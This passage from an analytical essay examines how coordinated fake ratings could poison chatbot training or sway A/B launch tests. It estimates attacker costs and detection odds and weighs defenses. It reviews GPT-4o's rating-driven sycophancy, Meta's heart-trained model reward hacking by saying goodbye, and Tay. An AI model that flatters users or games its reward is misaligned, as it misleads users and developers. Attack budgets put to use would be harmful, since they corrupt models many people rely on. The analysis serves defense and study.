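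The cost to the funded operation depends most on how many ratings each account can submit. If an account could submit 1,000 ratings unnoticed, the attacker would need 250 accounts, which would cost only $750 even at $3 each. If the developer counted only one rating per account, the attacker would need 250,000 accounts, at $65,000 to $750,000. A developer can limit ratings per account without detecting any attackers. Even a cap of 200 ratings per user, like OpenAI's 2022 cap on prompts, would force this attacker to have at least 1,250 accounts, however well they imitated ordinary users.

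If the developer used only ratings from subscribers who pay $20 a month, the attacker would have to spend another $100,000 to $1 million for one month. But the developer would lose the ratings of free users, who are presumably the majority.

### Why a larger attack costs more per rating

In the formula, ten times as many ratings need ten times as many accounts, which cost ten times as much if m and the price per account stay the same. A larger attack can change both.

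The price of accounts limits an attacker less than how much they can do with each one. University of Cambridge researchers found that the price of verifying an account rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp before 61 national elections, probably because demand increased. An attacker who buys 25,000 accounts at once might also push prices up, but a rise of that size would barely change the budget.

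Rate limits make an attacker choose between buying more accounts and taking longer. An account limited to 20 messages a day can cast at most 20 votes in a day or 600 in a month, so an attacker who wants a month's worth of votes in one day needs 30 times as many accounts. But an attacker who spreads the votes over a month has to keep the accounts open all that time, while the developer collects more evidence about each of them.

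Huang and colleagues tested one way to use such evidence, by comparing each voter's choices with those of typical users. The test caught attackers who voted at random whenever their favored model wasn't involved, but an attacker could easily avoid it by following the public ranking. The researchers could catch that attacker too if the site published slightly wrong rankings, but this would misinform everyone else. A chatbot company publishes no ratings for an attacker to copy, which gives it an advantage. Ordinary users also rate only 0.1% to 0.6% of messages in the available data, so an account that rates every answer does so 170 to 1,000 times as often as the average.

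Spreading the votes over more accounts makes each one less conspicuous but gives the developer more accounts to connect. A group of n accounts contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair may share a payment method, a schedule or a style of prompt. Three accounts form three pairs, 2,500 form about 3 million, and 25,000 form about 312 million. Suppose the developer finds a link in each pair with a small probability q, independently of the others, and one link is enough to expose the whole group. The expected number of accounts whose ratings survive is then about

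$$n\, e^{-q n^2/2}$$

The expected number of accounts still in use rises and then falls as the group grows, peaking at n = 1/√q. If q is one in a million, 1,000 accounts leave an expected 607 in use, while 3,000 leave only 33. The value of q is invented, and links between real accounts aren't independent. Real groups can also grow much larger before a developer stops them, as the network of more than 20,000 accounts on Claude shows. Still, the risk to each account depends on the group's size, and the budget formula leaves that out.

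The loss is also hard to guard against. An attacker can make up for losing a random half of the accounts by buying twice as many, but a second batch in the same group won't help if there is a 50% chance that the developer finds the group and deletes everything. On X, the filters can drop the ratings of accounts that vote together too often, and a separate check recalculates each note's score without the 0.1% most active raters. Selvam and colleagues point out that a coalition becomes more visible each time its members rate another note together, so an attacker can't simply spread the cost of the accounts over many campaigns.

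The most effective protection in their analysis relies on ratings that the system requests, so it doesn't require identifying attackers. X now also computes a score from only the ratings it has asked contributors to give, and it holds a note back if that score is much lower than the usual one. If the system asked a random 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the price from $30 for ten accounts to $3,000 for a thousand. A chatbot company could similarly train only on side-by-side comparisons that it offers to randomly chosen users. If one message in a hundred brought such an offer, an attacker would have to send 25 million messages to cast 250,000 votes. The company would also collect far fewer honest ratings, but a service with billions of messages a day would probably still get enough.

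### Costs that money doesn't remove

Distillers can see at once whether their methods work. One company in Anthropic's September report made over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful techniques on a larger scale. Another redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model. Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable after the model's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's results, and targeted models it considered less well protected.

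Someone who submits dishonest ratings can't make any of these adjustments, because they have no way to tell whether their ratings were used in training. Attackers on X know more, because the company publishes all ratings of notes after 48 hours, along with the code that evaluates them. An attacker can rehearse cheaply on a model with public weights, but won't learn how the target company filters its ratings. If a campaign costs $100,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of working, each success costs $1 million on average. But the attacker doesn't know whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand, so they can't tell whether a second attempt is worth the money.

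An attacker who can't tell which months' ratings the developer will use for training has to keep voting all year to be safe. At $3 a month each, 25,000 accounts would cost $900,000 for the year, not counting the work of writing prompts. Volunteers would avoid that expense, but they would have to keep rating answers for months without ever seeing an effect.

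## What has moved deployed chatbots

User ratings have visibly changed chatbots that millions of people use, but in the known cases the ratings came from ordinary users. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered people. The flattery came partly from how the company had used their thumbs-up ratings. At Meta, a chatbot picked up a habit of saying goodbye when researchers gave heart reactions more weight in training. An attacker's ratings would have to affect a chatbot through the same training process.

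### How ratings helped make ChatGPT a flatterer

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Users soon complained that the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a tendency called *sycophancy*. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

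The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked good on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also thinks the ratings probably pushed the model toward flattery, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

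A modest change in the weight given to user approval can reverse what training rewards. Suppose flattery raises an answer's user approval score by 1 point and lowers its main reward, which has a weight of 1, by 0.3 points. If user approval has a weight of 0.2, a flattering answer loses 0.1 points overall, and the model learns to avoid flattery. At 0.4, the same answer gains 0.1 points, and the model learns to flatter, even though users' tastes haven't changed. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real weights or how many ratings it used.

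Ratings may not have been the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't seem to have published a comparison with the same update trained without the new reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion internally, which was that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But the late March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's CEO, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying in this way. The new reward was part of the April update, so it can't explain the March version's behavior. Ratings may still have contributed to that behavior, because OpenAI said in its first statement that it regularly uses thumbs feedback to train its models.

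OpenAI's engineers had built many candidates for the April update and narrowed them to a handful with tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. It chose to follow the A/B results rather than the impressions of a few experts.

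The live test was a poor check on the new reward because both measured how much users liked the answers at the time. If people give flattering answers more thumbs-ups, a model trained on thumbs-ups will flatter more, and it will then do well with other users who have the same taste. A planted false fact wouldn't make users like the model more, but it would still pass an A/B test because hardly any of them would come across it.

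OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These measures should make it harder for a broad change in personality to reach the public, whether or not an attacker caused it, but they would do little against a false claim on a subject that nobody tests.

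People also notice a change sooner when it is widespread. The flattery in HH appeared in ordinary conversations on many subjects, so complaints began right away. The March version was milder, and OpenAI was willing to go back to it because it had gains in math, science and coding that the company wanted to keep.

### What happened when Meta gave hearts more weight

Han and colleagues at Meta deliberately changed the signal weight and measured the result, so their test is better evidence of cause and effect than the OpenAI episode. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight of P[Love], the predictor of heart reactions, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The helpfulness and safety rewards kept their weights, so P[Love] made up 0%, 9% or 23% of the total weight. They then gave each version to a random group of Meta AI users.

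| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Users gave the middle version 9.7% more hearts and the last one 28% more. Responses became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original. The last one also showed clear *reward hacking*, meaning it raised its score in a way its designers didn't want. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time.

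Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. The largest gap here, 0.25 points, means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. The loss is real but small for a change that brought 28% more hearts.

The goodbyes came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users tend to leave a heart when a pleasant conversation ends, so they may have been rewarding the whole conversation rather than its last line. The predictor learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye sooner, which no user had asked for.

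### How training turns a mild preference into a habit

Han and colleagues' training, like that in *Best-of-Venom*, moves the chatbot toward the highest-scoring of several responses, in this case four. If 0.72% of responses contain a goodbye, at least one of the four does 2.8% of the time. So if the predictor always chose the goodbye and the chatbot copied its choices perfectly, a single round of selection would almost quadruple the number of goodbyes. The last version also ended up at 2.8%, but this is a coincidence, because its training ran for about 10,000 steps, the predictor didn't always choose the goodbye, and a drift penalty limited how far the chatbot could move. Still, the calculation shows how fast selection can amplify a phrase that has a slight but consistent advantage.

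Raising the weight of user ratings from 0 to 0.1 produced about 60% of the total increase in goodbyes, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 produced the rest. A developer who cuts the weight to a third therefore can't count on cutting the side effects to a third.

The other rewards restrained the chatbot only indirectly. Each of Meta's three reward models had its own set of prompts, so when the chatbot answered a prompt from the heart set, only P[Love] scored the response. The helpfulness reward could discourage goodbyes on its own prompts, but that effect had to carry over to the heart prompts. The separate prompt sets would also help an attacker who had poisoned the heart predictor, because the helpfulness model might never score the planted claim. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response also gets a high helpfulness score.

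Meta had a similar problem with its AI characters, although there the main reward came from annotators' preferences. Training over-optimized the reward for the twelfth version of the model. A reward model trained on user traffic preferred the new version's responses in 70.7% of comparisons, but one trained on internal conversations preferred them in only 43.7%. The results with live users were consistent with the second reward model, as the share of people using the characters barely changed and the amount they used them fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and keep the preference for a new version below 65%.

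The failure of the twelfth version shows that training against any reward model risks amplification, whoever supplies the judgments. The failure was also one reason Nie and colleagues kept their predictors of user reactions out of reinforcement learning. The safeguards they adopted would catch a change that affects many responses, such as too many emojis, but would probably miss a false claim about one subject.

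### What the same effect would cost an attacker

Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of how many dishonest hearts would match users' honest preference for goodbyes. If 0.72% of the messages behind the training data contained "bye", and these messages were twice as likely to get a heart, they received about 1,440 of the 100,000 hearts in the training set, compared with about 720 without the preference. An attacker could create the same pattern for another equally common phrase by getting about 720 extra hearts into the training set.

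A small group could leave that many hearts, although it would have to leave more if the developer trained on only a sample of them. The phrase might then appear in 2.8% of responses instead of 0.7%, if the developer gave hearts a weight of 0.3 and released the model anyway. Meta's researchers recognized the goodbyes as a problem and think such habits limit how much weight hearts can get.

An attacker needs more votes to promote a more common trait. Suppose a million rated answers flatter the user and 80% of them get a thumbs-up, which is roughly the overall approval rate among rated Claude conversations. To raise that rate to 84%, an attacker would have to add 250,000 upvotes. Honest users would produce the same increase if they liked flattery slightly more than other answers. An attacker can't easily outvote a preference that many people share. Voting with that preference is easier, but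 the chatbot was already moving in that direction.

The attacker has the opposite problem with rare phrases, where dishonest votes count most but training has few chances to reinforce the phrase. A phrase that occurs in one message out of 100,000 would have about one honest heart in the training set, so 100 dishonest ones would dominate it. But the chatbot makes four attempts at each prompt, so it would write the phrase at least once for only about one prompt in 25,000. If the heart reward's 23% of the total weight also meant 23% of the 1.3 million training examples, training would have about 12 chances to reward the phrase, compared with about 8,400 for a goodbye.

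### Whether a few hearts could decide a launch

Instead of targeting training, an attacker could also try to influence the A/B test that precedes a launch. The GPT-4o update shows that such tests can outweigh experts' doubts, and they can involve surprisingly few ratings. In Meta's test, each version answered at least a million prompts but received only about 1,000 hearts. The middle version led the original by 97 hearts, a difference Han and colleagues report as statistically significant (p = 0.034).

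The significance follows from a short calculation. If every prompt is an independent trial, the random error in the difference between the two counts is about the square root of their sum:

$$\sqrt{1000+1097}\approx 46$$

A difference counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times this error, or about 90 hearts. If two equally good models were exactly tied, 90 dishonest hearts for one would make it look significantly better. In practice, chance would also add or subtract some hearts, so 90 would succeed about half the time and 180 almost always.

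This threshold grows with the square root of the number of hearts, so larger tests raise it less than proportionally. With 100,000 hearts per version, an attacker would need about 880 extra ones. That would be a lead of less than 1%, which a developer may not care about even if it is statistically significant.

One person could leave 90 hearts in an evening. Getting them into the right group is difficult because the developer assigns accounts at random. Meta typically gives each group 10% of its traffic for AI characters. If an attacker left one heart from each of 1,000 accounts, about 100 hearts would go to the new model, 100 to the current one, and 800 would have no effect on the test. The hearts for the two models would cancel out, apart from a random difference of about 14 in either direction.

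To favor one model, the attacker has to recognize it. Let n be the number of accounts, s the share of users in each group, and q the probability of correctly telling the two models apart. If each account leaves one heart whenever it seems to be talking to the new model, that model's average advantage is

$$n\,s\,(2q-1)$$

At q = 0.5, which is guessing, the advantage is zero. At q = 0.9 and s = 10%, an attacker needs about 1,200 accounts for a lead of 97 hearts. If only 1% of users were in each group, the attacker would need about 12,000.

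Recognizing the model takes work too. If goodbyes were the only clue, appearing in 2.8% of one model's responses and 0.72% of the other's, an attacker would have to read about 240 responses per account to identify the model correctly 90% of the time. For 1,200 accounts, that is about 290,000 prompts, or 2,400 hours at 30 seconds each. Clearer clues would reduce the effort, and many people could probably have recognized HH after a few messages. Attackers on Chatbot Arena can train software to tell models apart, but they need examples of each model's answers, which are hard to get for a model that hasn't been released.

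How the developer counts ratings also matters. Han and colleagues assigned users to groups at random but then treated each prompt as independent, so one account that leaves 97 hearts counts as much as 97 people. An attacker would need only one account in the right group. If each group gets 10% of users, getting one there takes about ten accounts on average. Testing ten accounts with 240 prompts each would take about 20 hours instead of 2,400.

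A careless attacker could also do damage without knowing which model they were rating. If one account left 97 hearts, whichever model it happened to get would look better. The attacker couldn't choose the winner, but the developer might still draw the wrong conclusion.

Counting each user only once removes this shortcut and also makes honest results more reliable. Some people leave many hearts, so the true random error in Meta's test was probably larger than 46 hearts. If it was even 9% larger, the lead of 97 hearts was not significant. The last version's lead of 280 hearts would be significant even if the error were almost three times as large.

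Nie and colleagues calculate their metrics for the AI characters by user. Their breadth metric records whether each person was active on each day of a seven-day test and averages over everyone in the group, so an account that sends a thousand messages in a day counts the same as one that sends a single message. Their depth metric adds up how much people use the characters, so a few extremely active accounts could still influence it. An attacker who wanted to change a launch decision would have to change both metrics, since Meta treats both as main indicators of success. The new model would also have to pass the other launch tests.

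### Why Tay was a different kind of failure

The best-known case of users deliberately spoiling a chatbot did not involve ratings. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter bot that imitated millennials' casual speech and was supposed to learn from the people it talked to. Users soon got it to post racist and offensive tweets. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), Microsoft deleted as many as 96,000 tweets and suspended the experiment. The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe.

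Some of the offensive tweets came from users asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires no training. According to PromptRiskDB, a website that collects records of attacks on AI systems, Tay also trained on its conversations, so repeated abuse skewed the data it learned from. It isn't clear how many of the tweets came from copying and how many from learning.

A rating button gives users neither of these powers. If someone gets a modern chatbot to repeat an insult, only that person sees it. The insult can affect other users only if the developer selects the rated conversation for training and the reward for the insult is strong enough to change the model. Tay's attackers could also see at once which messages worked, because the replies were public. Tay's closest modern counterpart is the type of chatbot Weeks and colleagues studied, which learns to imitate its users' messages.

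The attack on Tay and the coin-flip attack in *LLM Hypnosis* both put words into the prompt and rely on the chatbot to reproduce them. With Tay, the reproduced words were themselves the damage, while in the coin-flip attack they only give the attacker something to vote on.

### The search for a confirmed attack

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public, confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning a deployed chatbot's ratings. Han and colleagues mention adversarial feedback but don't describe a campaign.

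News reports and company disclosures describe coordinated abuse of chatbots for other purposes. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to an attempt to distill the model behind ChatGPT. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic disclosed in February were also used to copy a model. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to support covert influence campaigns. One group produced social media comments and images about data centers and electricity prices. These operators wanted the chatbot's output, and the disclosures don't mention any attempt to change it through ratings.

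An older incident outside the chatbot world resembles rating poisoning more closely. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed unusually many reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had used a program to turn one file into many variants and had submitted them to VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. Some variants didn't even run, but they were still classified as ransomware. VirusTotal, like a thumbs-up button, was open to everyone, and a detector trained on the reports would have learned from the useless files. The variants could be spotted because they were so similar and all had the same compile time.

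The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because what companies find depends on what they look for. In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. It isn't publicly known whether any company searches its ratings for coordinated votes, and a company that found some might remove them without saying so.

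The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against large campaigns than against small ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have found networks of thousands of accounts and published the results, so a rating campaign of that size would have had a fair chance of becoming public. A few accounts that left 250 votes on an obscure subject would probably have escaped attention, especially if the votes had no effect.

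Even a developer that suspected an attack would find it hard to confirm that one had succeeded. It would have to find the dishonest votes, check that they were used in training, and retrain the model without them to see whether the behavior disappeared. Outsiders can't do any of this, so if a chatbot repeats a false claim, they can't tell whether it learned the claim from ratings, picked it up from a web page or made it up.
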